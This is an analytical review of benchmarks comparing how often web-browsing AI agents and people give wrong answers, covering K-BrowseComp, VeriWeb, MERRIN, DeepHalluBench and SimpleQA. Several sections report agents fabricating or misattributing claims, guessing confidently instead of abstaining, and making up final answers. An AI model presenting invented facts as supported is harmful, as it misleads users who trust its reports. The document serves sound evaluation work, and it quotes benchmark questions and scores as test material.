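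The time limit also lowers people's wrong share. All 44 of their unanswered attempts ran the full half hour, so nobody gave up early, and with more time they would have submitted more answers, some of them wrong. If they had answered all sixty questions at the same error rate, they would have given about 26 wrong answers, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. The questions they left blank were probably harder than the ones they answered, so the number could be higher.

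Caution probably played a part too. A wrong answer and a blank both scored zero, so participants could have guessed without penalty when time ran out, but they left most questions blank. The instructions may have made GPT-5.5 less cautious. The researchers marked answers the same way as BrowseComp. BrowseComp's prompt, as reproduced in EvalScope (a toolkit for running benchmarks), has a field for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and doesn't mention any penalty for errors. A model that follows that format has to put something in the answer line.

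Penalizing errors afterwards, when the solver didn't know about the penalty, is still a fair test of how readily it declines by default. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately scores products this way for that purpose. But the result doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have behaved if told that errors would lose it points.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 would have guessed anyway. In Jackson and colleagues' closed-book test, models are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 got 57% of that test right, the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The model compared with people was therefore unusually prone to guessing.

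Some newer models guess far less. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised version of the test from October 2026, reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the difference in rates is very large. A newer model might have answered far fewer of the sixty Korean questions incorrectly.

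The effect of limiting GPT-5.5 to ten searches is harder to assess. People could search as often as they liked for half an hour. Over the full human-written set, GPT-5.5 used an average of 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.3 when it was wrong. The researchers argue from this that too little searching was not the main problem. But an average of 9.3 means that at least 65% of the failed attempts used nine or ten searches, so many of them may have run out of searches. For comparison, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. The limit could also explain part of the drop from the 84.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, but the researchers did not rerun the model with a higher limit.

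### Going wrong after finding the evidence

The researchers read through the models' failed attempts and sorted them into nine types. One covers attempts that broke off or ended without a valid answer. The others are:

- starting with a poor search strategy
- failing to reach evidence inside an awkwardly built site
- failing to connect facts from different sources
- misreading a table, list or database page
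- choosing the wrong source or candidate from the search results
- failing to recognize a rare name, an alias or a variant spelling
- losing track of some of the question's conditions
- making a mistake in counting, comparing or working out dates

Many failures happened after the agent had found relevant pages. In the pattern the researchers call candidate capture, the agent settles on a plausible candidate before checking it against the whole question. One question described a television drama and asked for a song from its soundtrack. The agent needed to identify the drama before looking through its songs, but it started with the clues about the soundtrack and lyrics, which led it to the wrong drama, *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*. It then answered with "Trapped Heart", a song from that drama's soundtrack.

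Once an agent has made this mistake, further searching can make it worse. The agent finds more information about the candidate it has chosen and treats unchecked conditions as met. Its answer then has real evidence behind it, so a user who looked up "Trapped Heart" would find that it does belong to *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and would catch the error only by going back to the clues that identified the drama.

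An agent can also check every condition and still fail. One question described a K-pop group by its members' nationalities, the competitions they entered before their debut and the albums they released. The agent searched for each clue separately but applied them to different groups. It answered Winner, which did not meet the album condition. The correct answer was Ladies' Code.

The machine-written questions target these weaknesses. Claude Code labelled 59 of the 100 as involving misread tables, lists or similar pages. One asks for the size of a PDF file in a polar research institute's online archive. The agent found the right part of the archive but reported the size of a neighbouring file, 1.56 MB instead of 698.85 kB. A person who reaches the right page can read off the number, which may partly explain why people did better on this set. The researchers warn that the sample is too small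 to show which set is harder for people.

### Whether models hallucinate less than people

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that whether models hallucinate more than people "really depends how you measure it", and that he suspected "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He was answering a question from TechCrunch at a press briefing during the company's first developer conference. BusinessGhana reprints the report as *AI models hallucinate less than humans*.

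The headline on the reprint leaves out the "probably". Gülen (2025) kept the doubt in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*. Amodei argued more broadly that hallucination would not stop AI from reaching human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said earlier that week that current models had too many "holes" and got too many obvious questions wrong. TechCrunch observed that Amodei's claim was hard to check because most hallucination benchmarks compare models only with each other.

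The sixty Korean questions allow a limited check of the claim, and Amodei was right that the answer depends on the measure. The claim clearly fails on wrong share, since GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 40% of the questions and people gave false answers to 12%. Jackson and colleagues' hallucination rate also goes against it. The results for error rate when answering neither support nor contradict it, because 44% and 48% are too close to separate with so few human answers.

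GPT-5.5 scores higher than people on accuracy, and also when a wrong answer loses fewer points than a correct one gains. People failed to answer 85% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5. But most of the human failures were blanks, which are not hallucinations.

Amodei may also have had a different comparison in mind. He was talking about models in general, a year before this test, and pointed out that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes all the time. People mostly make those mistakes while talking or working, when they don't have half an hour to look up each fact or the option of saying nothing. They might do much worse than 12% under those conditions, but the Korean test does not measure that.

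He did concede that models' confidence when they make false statements might be a problem. GPT-5.5's 32% calibration error on the human-written questions is consistent with that concern. The participants submitted only an answer or a blank, so their calibration is unknown.

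## VeriWeb and MERRIN, where the time limit sets the human score

People answered 15% of the sixty Korean questions correctly. Human scores on other benchmarks range from zero to above 90%, and much of that variation comes from how long people had, which tools they could use and how the researchers chose the questions.

The best-known high human score comes from GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that Grégoire Mialon and colleagues released in 2023. Most of the tasks combine web search, file reading and simple reasoning. People got 92% of them right, and GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%. The gap narrowed quickly, and in February 2025 OpenAI reported 67% for its Deep Research agent. Benchmark makers have since moved to tasks that agents still fail, many of which also take people a long time.

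### VeriWeb's assumed perfect score

*VeriWeb* (2025), by the VeriGUI Team, gives agents 302 long research tasks. One asks for the earliest known warship that sank on its maiden voyage, plus the year it sank, the year it was salvaged, its location, the museum that displays it and the name of an anchor-related artefact. The average answer has about six such items. The success rate is the share of tasks with a fully correct answer, and the completion rate gives partial credit for the share of items that are correct. The best success rate was 10.3% and the best completion rate was 36.2%, both from 2025 models.

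The team puts human performance "very close to 100%" because people wrote the reference answers. Thirty annotators with at least a bachelor's degree wrote them in sessions of one to two hours, for $50 per task. Two review teams then independently checked each answer and sent faulty ones back for revision.

Writing an answer key in this way is much easier than solving the question. The annotators worked from a list of subtasks leading to the answer, while an agent normally gets only the overall question. They could reword a task to fit what they found. Reviewers told them what was wrong and let them try again, and the team dropped tasks that still failed. Most importantly, the annotators' final answers became the key, so they would score 100% even where they were mistaken.

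Some of them were wrong. In the shipwreck task, the key to one subtask gives 1906 as the year the *Lusitania* sank, but the ship was launched in 1906 and sank in 1915. Another key credits the Vasa Museum with discovering the *Vasa*, which searchers located in 1956, more than thirty years before the museum opened. These errors don't change the ship named in the final answer, but every reviewer missed them.

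The team also ran a real test with five new people, again with at least a bachelor's degree. It paid them $20 per task and gave them 12 minutes for each. They attempted 50 tasks, ten from each of five difficulty levels, and completed none. With a sample this small, their true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The table gives completion rates for people and some of the agents, with an average that weights the five levels equally.

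| | Minutes per task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 (limit) | 47% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | about 12 | 93% | 47% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 33.0% |
| o3, deep research | about 12 | 75% | 63% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5, search engine | about 4 | 80% | 58% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 28.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | about 10 | 78% | 31% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 26.6% |
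| GPT-5, browser | about 10 | 34% | 35% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5, several agents together | about 40 | 17% | 15% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |

Of the 20 agent set-ups in the full results, nine had a higher average score than people, ten had a lower one and one tied. GPT-5 scored above or below people depending on the software it ran in.

Comparing agents with people within each level is less informative, because the team defined the levels by how well agents had done. Level 1 contains the tasks that at least one agent had completed, so agents look strong there, and Level 5 contains those on which no agent had made any progress. The team did not use human results to set the levels, but people's completion rate also falls across them, from 47% to 1%, so the tasks that are hard for agents are evidently also hard for people with limited time.

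The team set the twelve-minute limit to match the usual running time of the deep research and browser agents. It is between a tenth and a fifth of the time the annotators spent. The limit is sensible for comparing how much a person and an agent return in twelve minutes, but an agent can get through far more pages in that time. Neither the test nor the assumed 100% shows how people would do with an hour.

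The completion rate is also a poor measure of hallucination, because false items and missing items both lower it. The team had GPT-5 label the errors in each of the agents' answers. It marked 248 of o3's 302 deep research answers as containing misinformation, compared with 81 of GPT-5's browser answers, which mostly failed by leaving things out. Nobody labelled the human answers, so it is unclear whether the people in the test wrote down false items or ran out of time.

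### Five undergraduates and fifty questions

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MERRIN*, gave people shorter tasks and set no deadline. Each of the 162 questions requires evidence from an image, video or sound recording, but there is no hint of this in the wording. For example, a chart is needed to find the year in which Safari overtook Internet Explorer in global market share according to StatCounter. Five undergraduates worked on a random 50 questions using ordinary web search and no AI tools, and could write "Unanswerable" if they found nothing.

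Both agents in the comparison ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One used the model's built-in search, which handles text and images. The other had extra tools for reading web pages and watching videos.

| | People | Agent with extra tools | Agent with built-in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.4% | 40.1% | 30.9% |
| Correct within five minutes | 59.2% | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Average time, minutes | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
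| Searches per question | 2.9 | 9.1 | 9.8 |

The human score of 71.4% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 50. The human figures fit 35 out of 49, so one question seems to be missing. The agents' figures fit the full 162 questions, so people and agents did not answer the same set. The difference matters less because the researchers drew the human questions at random. The margin of error on the human score is about 12 points either way, and people's lead over both agents is too large to be chance.

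The choice of questions and tools explains part of that lead, though. The researchers revised or removed questions that ChatGPT could consistently answer with web browsing, which biases the benchmark against models. The agent with built-in search also couldn't watch videos, and its average accuracy over three runs rose from 29.0% to 37.5% when the researchers added a video tool. But access was not the main obstacle, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 47.7% of questions correctly even when it was given the right sources.

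The researchers calculated the five-minute score afterward by counting any slower answer as incorrect, using times the students had recorded themselves. This changed six of the 35 correct answers to incorrect. The students did not have to stop at five minutes. With a real limit, some might have hurried and finished in time, and others might have guessed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people use extra time much better than agents do, since people gained 12.2 points after the first five minutes and the better agent gained 6.1. This is less convincing when the gains are measured as a share of each solver's correct answers. About 17% of people's correct answers came after five minutes, compared with 15% of that agent's (10 of 65). The agent gained fewer points mainly because it answered fewer questions correctly overall. Only the agent with built-in search gained almost nothing, with two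 of its 50 correct answers coming after five minutes.

The comparison of search skill has a similar problem. The paper reports that 38.1% of the pages people used were reference sources, compared with 1.8% for the agent with extra tools. But people listed only the pages they opened, while the agent's figure appears to cover every address its searches returned, about 64 per question. Both came across roughly one reference source per question.

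#### What the students got wrong

Most of the students' mistakes were small. In 43% of their wrong answers, they had found the right source but miscounted, for example by one album cover or one second of video. In another 29%, they took the wrong detail from the right source, such as a value from the wrong moment in a video. Another 14% were too vague ("conservation law" for "conservation of charge"), and the remaining 14% had more basic errors.

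All of these count as wrong answers, even a miscount by one. The researchers did not sort the agents' mistakes into the same categories, so it is unclear whether agents make proportionally fewer such slips.

The paper also does not report how often the students wrote "Unanswerable". They failed to get 14 of the 49 questions right, and the percentages for the four error categories fit either 14 wrong answers (6, 4, 2 and 2) or seven (3, 2, 1 and 1). If there were 14, the students never wrote "Unanswerable", and 29% of their answers were wrong. If there were seven, they wrote "Unanswerable" for seven other questions, and 17% of their remaining 42 answers were wrong.

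Both figures are lower than the one for Google's Gemini Deep Research agent, which the researchers also tested. The agent got 33.3% of the questions right and failed to finish within 15 minutes on 33.1%. If it gave a definite answer to the rest, about half of its answers were wrong. This is a clearer human advantage than in the Korean test, where people and GPT-5.5 had similar error rates when they answered. The advantage may not carry over to questions that text alone can answer, since Deep Research relied on built-in search.

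### Giving people the agents' search engine

On the open web, people and agents often search with different tools. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) removes most of that difference with a fixed collection of 800 PDF files, about 18,600 pages. People answered 500 questions about the files using the same keyword search engine as the agents. The software recorded every query and page view.

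People and the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. When people were given the right pages and didn't have to search, they scored 99.4%.

The study also separates wrong answers from missing ones. Its error analysis counts 86 questions that people failed, slightly fewer than the headline accuracy implies, probably because the researchers adjusted that figure for estimated grading errors. The breakdown works out as follows:

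| Outcome for people | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 414 |
| Wrong, without finding the right document | 11 |
| Wrong, with the right document but not the right page | 23 |
| Wrong, with a right page in hand | 47 |
| No answer | 5 |

People therefore got 16.2% of all the questions wrong, and 16.4% of the ones they answered. The two figures are close because people left only 1% of the questions blank, compared with 73% in the Korean test. Most of the PDF questions were much quicker, with a median time of two minutes, so people rarely had reason to give up.

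By the same analysis, Gemini 3 Pro failed about 87 questions, so its wrong share was at most 17.4%. Neither Gemini nor people were clearly more prone to wrong answers, whereas in the Korean test GPT-5.5's wrong share was far higher than people's.

People and Gemini had equal scores but often failed different questions. People solved 54 that Gemini failed, Gemini solved 53 that people failed, and both failed about 33. At least one was right on roughly 93% of the 500 questions, although a user would still need a way to tell which answer to trust when they differed.

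Many of the human mistakes came from careless reading. One person, asked which trousers a company did not allow, listed the ones it did. Another gave a calendar year when the question asked how long something took, and a third reported the second-largest penalty in a legal case instead of the largest. Such errors almost disappeared when people received the right pages, which suggests that searching makes people read less carefully. That is only part of the explanation, because some questions need several pages and a person with "a right page" may have been missing another.

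People and the agent worked under similar but not identical conditions. After a search, people could read the whole document, while the agent saw images of the five best-matching pages and had to search again to see others. The researchers report that people reached about 50% accuracy with their first query and Gemini only 12%. Some of that gap may reflect the interface, since people could read more pages without a second query. Gemini's first query found the right document about 70% of the time, close to the 80% for people, so it often kept searching after it had found the right file.

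*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, makes a similar but smaller comparison, using three annotators and 30 questions, with and without the right pages. With only 30 questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The full benchmark has 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, 89,000 pages in total. Leading models got less than 5% right from memory and less than 12% with web access, while agents given the bulletins averaged 34.1%. The gap between humans and models would therefore depend heavily on which of these scores was used.

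### What a sound baseline needs

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that current practice is neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims that models outperform people. They recommended standards for the whole process, from choosing whom the baseline should represent to reporting the results. Their concerns about the sample, recruitment, incentives and equal conditions apply directly to VeriWeb's timed test and MERRIN.

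| | *VeriWeb*, timed test | *MERRIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Five people and 50 tasks, spread evenly over levels based on agents' results | Five people and a random 50 of 162 questions |
| Recruitment | At least a bachelor's degree; not involved in writing the answers | Undergraduates; no selection method given |
| Incentives | $20 per task; no bonus for accuracy mentioned | No payment mentioned |
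| Equal conditions | Time limit close to the running time of two of the four agent types | Same web, but one agent could not watch videos; agents answered all 162 questions |
| Wrong answers separate from no answers | No | No, although people could write "Unanswerable" |

Each study had only five participants, so one person can noticeably change the result, as in the Korean test. Adding questions makes the score more precise for those five but doesn't make them more representative of other people. Neither study sought out professional researchers or subject specialists, so both baselines describe educated generalists. That is a reasonable standard for a consumer search product, but a law firm or newsroom would want to compare an agent with its own staff.

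Neither study describes any reward for correct answers in its human test. The VeriGUI Team gave a $20 bonus to the two teams that reviewed each reference answer, with 80% going to the team that gave better feedback. But the people in the timed test got a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for rechecking an answer.

Incentives also affect how readily people guess. Wang and colleagues told their students to check each answer against a second source when possible, which favours caution, but did not say how a wrong answer would be scored compared with "Unanswerable". A fairer test would tell people and agents the same penalty for wrong answers before they began, and pay people according to their scores.

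## DeepHalluBench and errors made along the way

The record of how a browsing agent reached its final answer can run to hundreds of statements, even when the answer is a single name. Most benchmarks grade only the answer. The K-BrowseComp researchers had to read failed attempts by hand to see what had gone wrong. DeepHalluBench, released in January 2026 and since revised, automates much of this reading and turns the results into error rates.

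*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepHalluBench, a benchmark for browsing agents that plan each search, summarize the results and then write a report. The software splits the record of an agent's work into atomic claims, planned actions and the separate conditions in the user's question. A sample of 20 records averaged about 286 claims and 155 actions each. The software leaves out statements containing words such as "may" or "likely", so agents aren't penalized for wrong guesses that they hedge this way.

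### The four error types

A grounding error is a claim without proper support. The claim is fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. For example, a page announces a product launch, and the agent claims that the launch raised quarterly revenue by 15%. The score is

grounding = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

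"Fabricated" is a strong word for this, because it also covers true facts that the agent learned in training but that appear on no retrieved page. DeepHalluBench checks the agent's working summaries as well as its final report.

The second type is useful evidence that the agent retrieved and then ignored, as when it finds the company's own accounts but takes its figures from a blog. The software groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. A group counts as used if any passage in it supported a claim that passed the check. Each ignored group adds a penalty:

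penalty = passages in the group × lower-ranked groups used / rank of the group

The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. Suppose four groups, in order of relevance, contain 2, 2, 3 and 1 passages, and the agent uses the second and fourth. Ignoring the first gives a penalty of 2 × 2 / 1 = 4, and ignoring the third adds 3 × 1 / 3 = 1. Ignoring the first two would have been worst, with a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. The formula penalizes an agent for using less relevant groups over more relevant ones, but not for using little evidence, so an agent that used only the top group would score zero.

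An agent makes an intent error when it neglects a condition in the user's question or acts on a misreading of the question. For example, it might ignore "full-time" in a request for job openings, or research medieval banking rules for a question about the 2008 financial crisis.

intent = misdirected actions / all actions + neglected conditions / all conditions

The two fractions have different denominators, so their sum is not a percentage of anything and could in principle reach 2. The software counts a condition as neglected if none of the agent's actions was closely related to it. It applies a lenient standard to actions, counting them as misdirected only if they are completely irrelevant.

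The last type, propagation, covers actions that rest on an earlier false claim:

propagation = actions built on false claims / all actions

The Korean agent that settled on the wrong television drama and then searched that drama's soundtrack made this kind of error.

### How the software checks a claim

In the first round, the software compares each claim in the final report with the pages cited for it, and each claim in the working summaries with everything the agent retrieved. It splits the pages into blocks of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to the claim. A small model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, accepts the claim if it assigns a probability above 99% that a block supports it. Otherwise a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides. In tests, the small model settled about 40% of claims without the larger one, which makes the procedure cheaper to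 run.

The software checks failed claims a second time. If a claim had a citation, the software searches all the other retrieved pages and labels the claim misattributed if one supports it and fabricated if none does. If a claim came from the working summaries, the software compares it with earlier claims that passed and accepts it if it is a reasonable inference from them. For example, a claim that a blogger organized a summer workshop still fails if the earlier claims show only that searches for the blogger's events found nothing.

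Zhan and colleagues tested the check on claims that people had already labelled. It was right on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, and 87.3% from SciFact-Open, which draws on scientific abstracts. The FEVER result overstates the check's accuracy, because the researchers chose one of the software's settings for giving the best FEVER score and, judging by its name, the small model was trained partly on FEVER.

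SciFact-Open is the better guide, and its 12.7% error rate is large enough to matter. Suppose the check makes that proportion of mistakes on supported and unsupported claims alike, and labels 22% of an agent's claims unsupported. The true share *u* then satisfies

0.873u + 0.127(1 − u) = 0.22

which gives about 12%, little more than half the measured rate. The error could also run the other way, because the instructions tell the larger model to accept a claim when in doubt.

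Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science reviewed other parts of the procedure on 20 records outside the benchmark. They checked whether the software had captured the records faithfully, split them sensibly, and judged actions and error chains correctly. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.83, which doesn't show how often the software was right. On the first pass, the annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the units. The researchers rewrote the software's instructions, and the figure fell to about 46% on the second pass and 4% on the third. All three passes seem to have covered the same 20 records, so the software may do worse on new ones.

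### Similar totals, different mistakes

The researchers tested commercial agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen) and xAI (Grok), and an open-source agent from Salesforce. All date from 2025. An earlier version of the paper gives these scores for four of the commercial agents, with the two kinds of grounding error added together in the third column:

| | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total without proper support | Ignored-evidence score |
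|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10.9% | 10.8% | 21.7% | 27.9% |
| OpenAI | 14.8% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen | 11.6% | 11.5% | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The totals are nearly equal, especially given the errors in the check. OpenAI's agent fabricated the most claims of the four and misattributed the fewest, while Perplexity's fabricated the fewest and misattributed the most. Fabrication is worse for a user because a fabricated claim, unlike a misattributed one, has no support anywhere in the pages the agent found.

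Each agent had weaknesses as well as strengths. Qwen had the best score for ignored evidence but the highest total of badly supported claims. OpenAI's agent neglected only 4% of users' conditions, compared with nearly 19% for Gemini and Perplexity, but it took misdirected actions more often than either.

The revised version describes similar trade-offs across all six agents. Grok fabricated the most claims and had the worst score for ignored evidence. Salesforce's agent fabricated few claims, but it misattributed far more than any other and covered the user's conditions worst. OpenAI's agent covered those conditions best but fabricated the second most claims.

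These rates are not typical of everyday use, because the researchers picked questions on which agents did badly. They started with 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks. In the revised version, two open-source agents that were not being tested attempted them all, and the researchers kept the 25 from each benchmark with the worst average scores. The earlier version used Gemini's agent for this step, although it was also one of the agents being tested, so the table above may be unfair to Gemini.

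The commercial agents' records are also incomplete. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt them from the web pages each product shows its users, and the annotators could confirm only that the software had copied what was shown. Grok's pages don't show its planning, so it has no scores for intent or propagation. If a product doesn't show a page that its agent read, a claim based on that page looks fabricated. Companies also decide how much of an agent's work to show, which changes the number of claims in the denominator.

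### Questions with no answer

Half of the 100 questions have short answers. Twenty-five of these come from BrowseComp, and the researchers made the other 25 unanswerable by altering a detail in a solvable question. They changed an attribute of a person or institution in nine of them, a date in nine, a number in four and a logical relationship in three. One original question asks for a footballer born under Taurus who was the first from his birth country to play in the English Premier League. The altered version says Scorpio, and an agent has to look up the footballer's birthday to reject it. Another original describes a university founded between 2000 and 2003 that celebrated the tenth anniversary of an overseas campus by 2023. The altered version changes the tenth anniversary to the fiftieth, which an agent can reject by arithmetic.

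The correct response to an altered question is to say it has no answer. The results below are counts out of 25. The paper gives each agent's total refusals, so the number for answerable questions comes from subtraction. The counts are approximate because each agent had two attempts per question and got credit if either was right. But the two attempts differed on at most three of the fifty questions.

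| | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Wrong share, all 50 | Error rate when answering, all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 | 80% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 | 64% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 | 40% | 100% |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 | 78% | 87% |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% |

Salesforce's agent has the lowest share of wrong answers and the highest overall accuracy, at 40%, though it answered no questions correctly. An agent that declined all fifty questions would have scored 50%, more than any agent tested.

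The researchers say that OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but Perplexity's declined more of the answerable ones. OpenAI's and Qwen's agents declined more of the unanswerable ones, but with only 25 questions of each kind, chance could easily explain either difference. Gemini declined seven questions, all of them answerable.

Declining an answerable question can be reasonable. Most people failed to solve BrowseComp questions within two hours, and a searcher who has found nothing usually can't tell whether an answer exists. Salesforce's agent may have been honestly reporting failed searches. Training agents to report failed searches honestly is a separate problem from training them to recognize a contradiction in the question.

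The scoring may also be too strict about what counts as a good response. The best response to a user who misremembered the footballer's star sign would give his name and note that he is a Taurus. The researchers spent about half an hour on each altered question checking that it had no answer. That is enough time to rule out the original answer, but it is harder to be sure that nobody else fits the altered question.

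### Where errors begin

To trace how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues linked each false claim to later false claims that it implied and to later actions that relied on it. Only the records of Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce included enough intermediate steps for this. The researchers divided each record into three equal stages. For both Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first stage. The researchers call this a domino effect and recommend correcting errors early.

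However, a figure near 57% is about what chance would produce. A link always runs from an earlier error to a later one. If two errors fall at random points in a record, the earlier one is in the first third unless both miss it, which has a probability of

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

If errors were spread evenly, the first would fall early even more often in longer chains. Real errors are not spread evenly, so this is only a rough comparison, but the result is weak evidence that early mistakes are especially damaging. A link between two errors also doesn't prove that one caused the other, since an agent can misread the same page twice.

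The propagation score shows little sign of a domino effect either. In the earlier version, 0.2% to 1.2% of the actions of Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity relied on false claims. With about 155 actions per record, the highest rate amounts to about two actions per record. But the score excludes false claims derived from other false claims, which the software counts as fabrications, so errors may spread more than it indicates.

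Salesforce's agent had a different pattern, making over 40% of its errors in the last stage. When the researchers replaced its language model, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-5 on 20 questions, the share of propagation in the last stage only fell from 43.4% to 42.7%. They conclude that such patterns come from the way the agent organizes its work rather than from the model, but a test of one agent on 20 questions is weak evidence for a general rule.

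Zhan and colleagues also looked for the mistake that caused each wrong short answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines this critical error as the earliest step whose correction, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned failure into success. The direct test is to go back to that step, correct it and let the agent continue, but this isn't possible with a commercial product's saved web page. The researchers instead had a language model read the record and pick the step, telling it to disregard mistakes that the agent later abandoned. The model most often chose a fabricated claim in a working summary. When the software had found no errors before the final answer, Salesforce's agent tended to decline, while the commercial agents often made up an answer.

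Some of the reported habits in how agents use evidence may also be artifacts of how they were measured. A topic group counts as used if any one of its passages supported a claim, so larger groups have more chances to count. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, agents ignored 84% of small groups and 74% of large ones, and the researchers infer that agents prefer information that is repeated often. But if an agent ignored each passage 84% of the time independently, it would ignore both passages in a group of two about 70% of the time, even with no such preference.

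The finding that agents draw less on later searches is more useful. They used fewer passages from those searches, and their scores for ignored evidence tended to worsen even as what they retrieved became more relevant. An agent can reasonably use later searches to confirm what it has already found, but if it settles on an answer too soon, it will miss a correction.

### Is a neglected condition a hallucination?

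One argument for the wider meaning is that checking citations can miss errors that matter to the user. Someone who asks for full-time jobs and gets a part-time one has a wrong answer, even if the job exists and the link works. Other researchers also use the word broadly. *AgentHallu*, a benchmark of 693 agent records, includes failures of planning, retrieval and tool use in its categories of hallucination.

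Invented content may also account for only a small part of the errors in research reports. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study by the AI team at Oppo, a Chinese phone maker, of about 1,000 reports. Nearly 20% of the errors came from plausible inventions, such as the claim that an investment fund returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years. A benchmark that counted only inventions would miss most of the errors in those reports.

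However, an agent that leaves a condition unchecked and tells the user so has said nothing false. DeepHalluBench still gives it the same neglect score as an agent that presents the condition as met, because the score is based on the agent's actions and not on the report's account of them. Ignored evidence is even further from the ordinary meaning of hallucination, since an agent can overlook a good page and still reach a correct, well-supported answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) takes a narrower approach, labelling only harmful errors in the 2,790 agent records it collected and distinguishing them from failed searches, tentative hypotheses and harmless noise.

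The wider definition can also change which agent looks more reliable. The earlier version of DeepHalluBench averaged the four types into a single score, which was 15.5% for OpenAI's agent and 20.8% for Perplexity's. Unsupported and misattributed claims contributed less than 1% of that gap, and ignored evidence and neglected conditions contributed the rest, so a reader who took the score for a rate of false claims would have been badly misled. The revised version compares agents on the separate measures, which is better. A neglected condition is best counted as a hallucination only when the final answer presents it as met.

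### What a human record would need

DeepHalluBench has no human baseline. A comparable human search record would have to include every query and the reason for it, the parts of each page the person saw, and what they concluded from them. The study of 800 PDF files came closest, because its log of queries and page views showed when people answered wrongly after viewing the right page. But such a log doesn't record what someone believed after reading, so it can't be used to detect a false conclusion that they later dropped.

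Researchers could ask people to think aloud or write a note after each page, although this would slow them down and probably make them more careful. Without this step, the comparison would favour people, because only the agent's passing mistakes would be recorded. Even with notes, wording would affect the results. The software would leave out a guess that a person muttered as "maybe it's this one", but would count the same guess as an error if an agent wrote it as a fact.

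Reviewing fifty human records as long as the agents' would also take one annotator roughly 60 to 120 hours. The two annotators needed 10 to 20 seconds per claim or action, or between 1.2 and 2.5 hours for a record of average length.

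## Error rates reported for AI products with live search

Researchers chose most of the questions described so far because agents or people often fail them. AI companies and journalists have also measured how often finished products make errors when they can search the web. The companies publish their figures in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. Some of these error rates are below 5% and one is above 60%, and much of this difference comes from the choice of questions.

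### SimpleQA with browsing switched on

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to test what models know without searching. Its 4,326 questions each have a single short answer that should not change over time. A search tool makes the test much easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports o3's results without web access. The results for o3 with browsing come from the ChatGPT agent card, which OpenAI published three weeks earlier. That card also covers PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts on people. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the other two.

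| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: o3 without web access | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| SimpleQA: o3 with browsing | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |
| SimpleQA: ChatGPT agent | 91.4% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| PersonQA: o3 with browsing | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| PersonQA: ChatGPT agent | 94.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

With search, o3 gave about 90% fewer wrong answers, although OpenAI updates its models and may have tested slightly different versions. Both products answered almost every question, so for each, the share of all questions it got wrong is nearly the same as the share of its answers that were wrong.

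Flaws in SimpleQA's grading may explain part of ChatGPT agent's higher error rate. But the agent also did worse than o3 on PersonQA, and OpenAI did not explain that result, so some of the gap may be real.

SimpleQA comes closer than most tests to having a human score. One person wrote each question and a second answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the questions, and 94.4% of those answers matched the agreed ones. This human score is below o3's and above ChatGPT agent's, but with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, only the difference from ChatGPT agent is clear.

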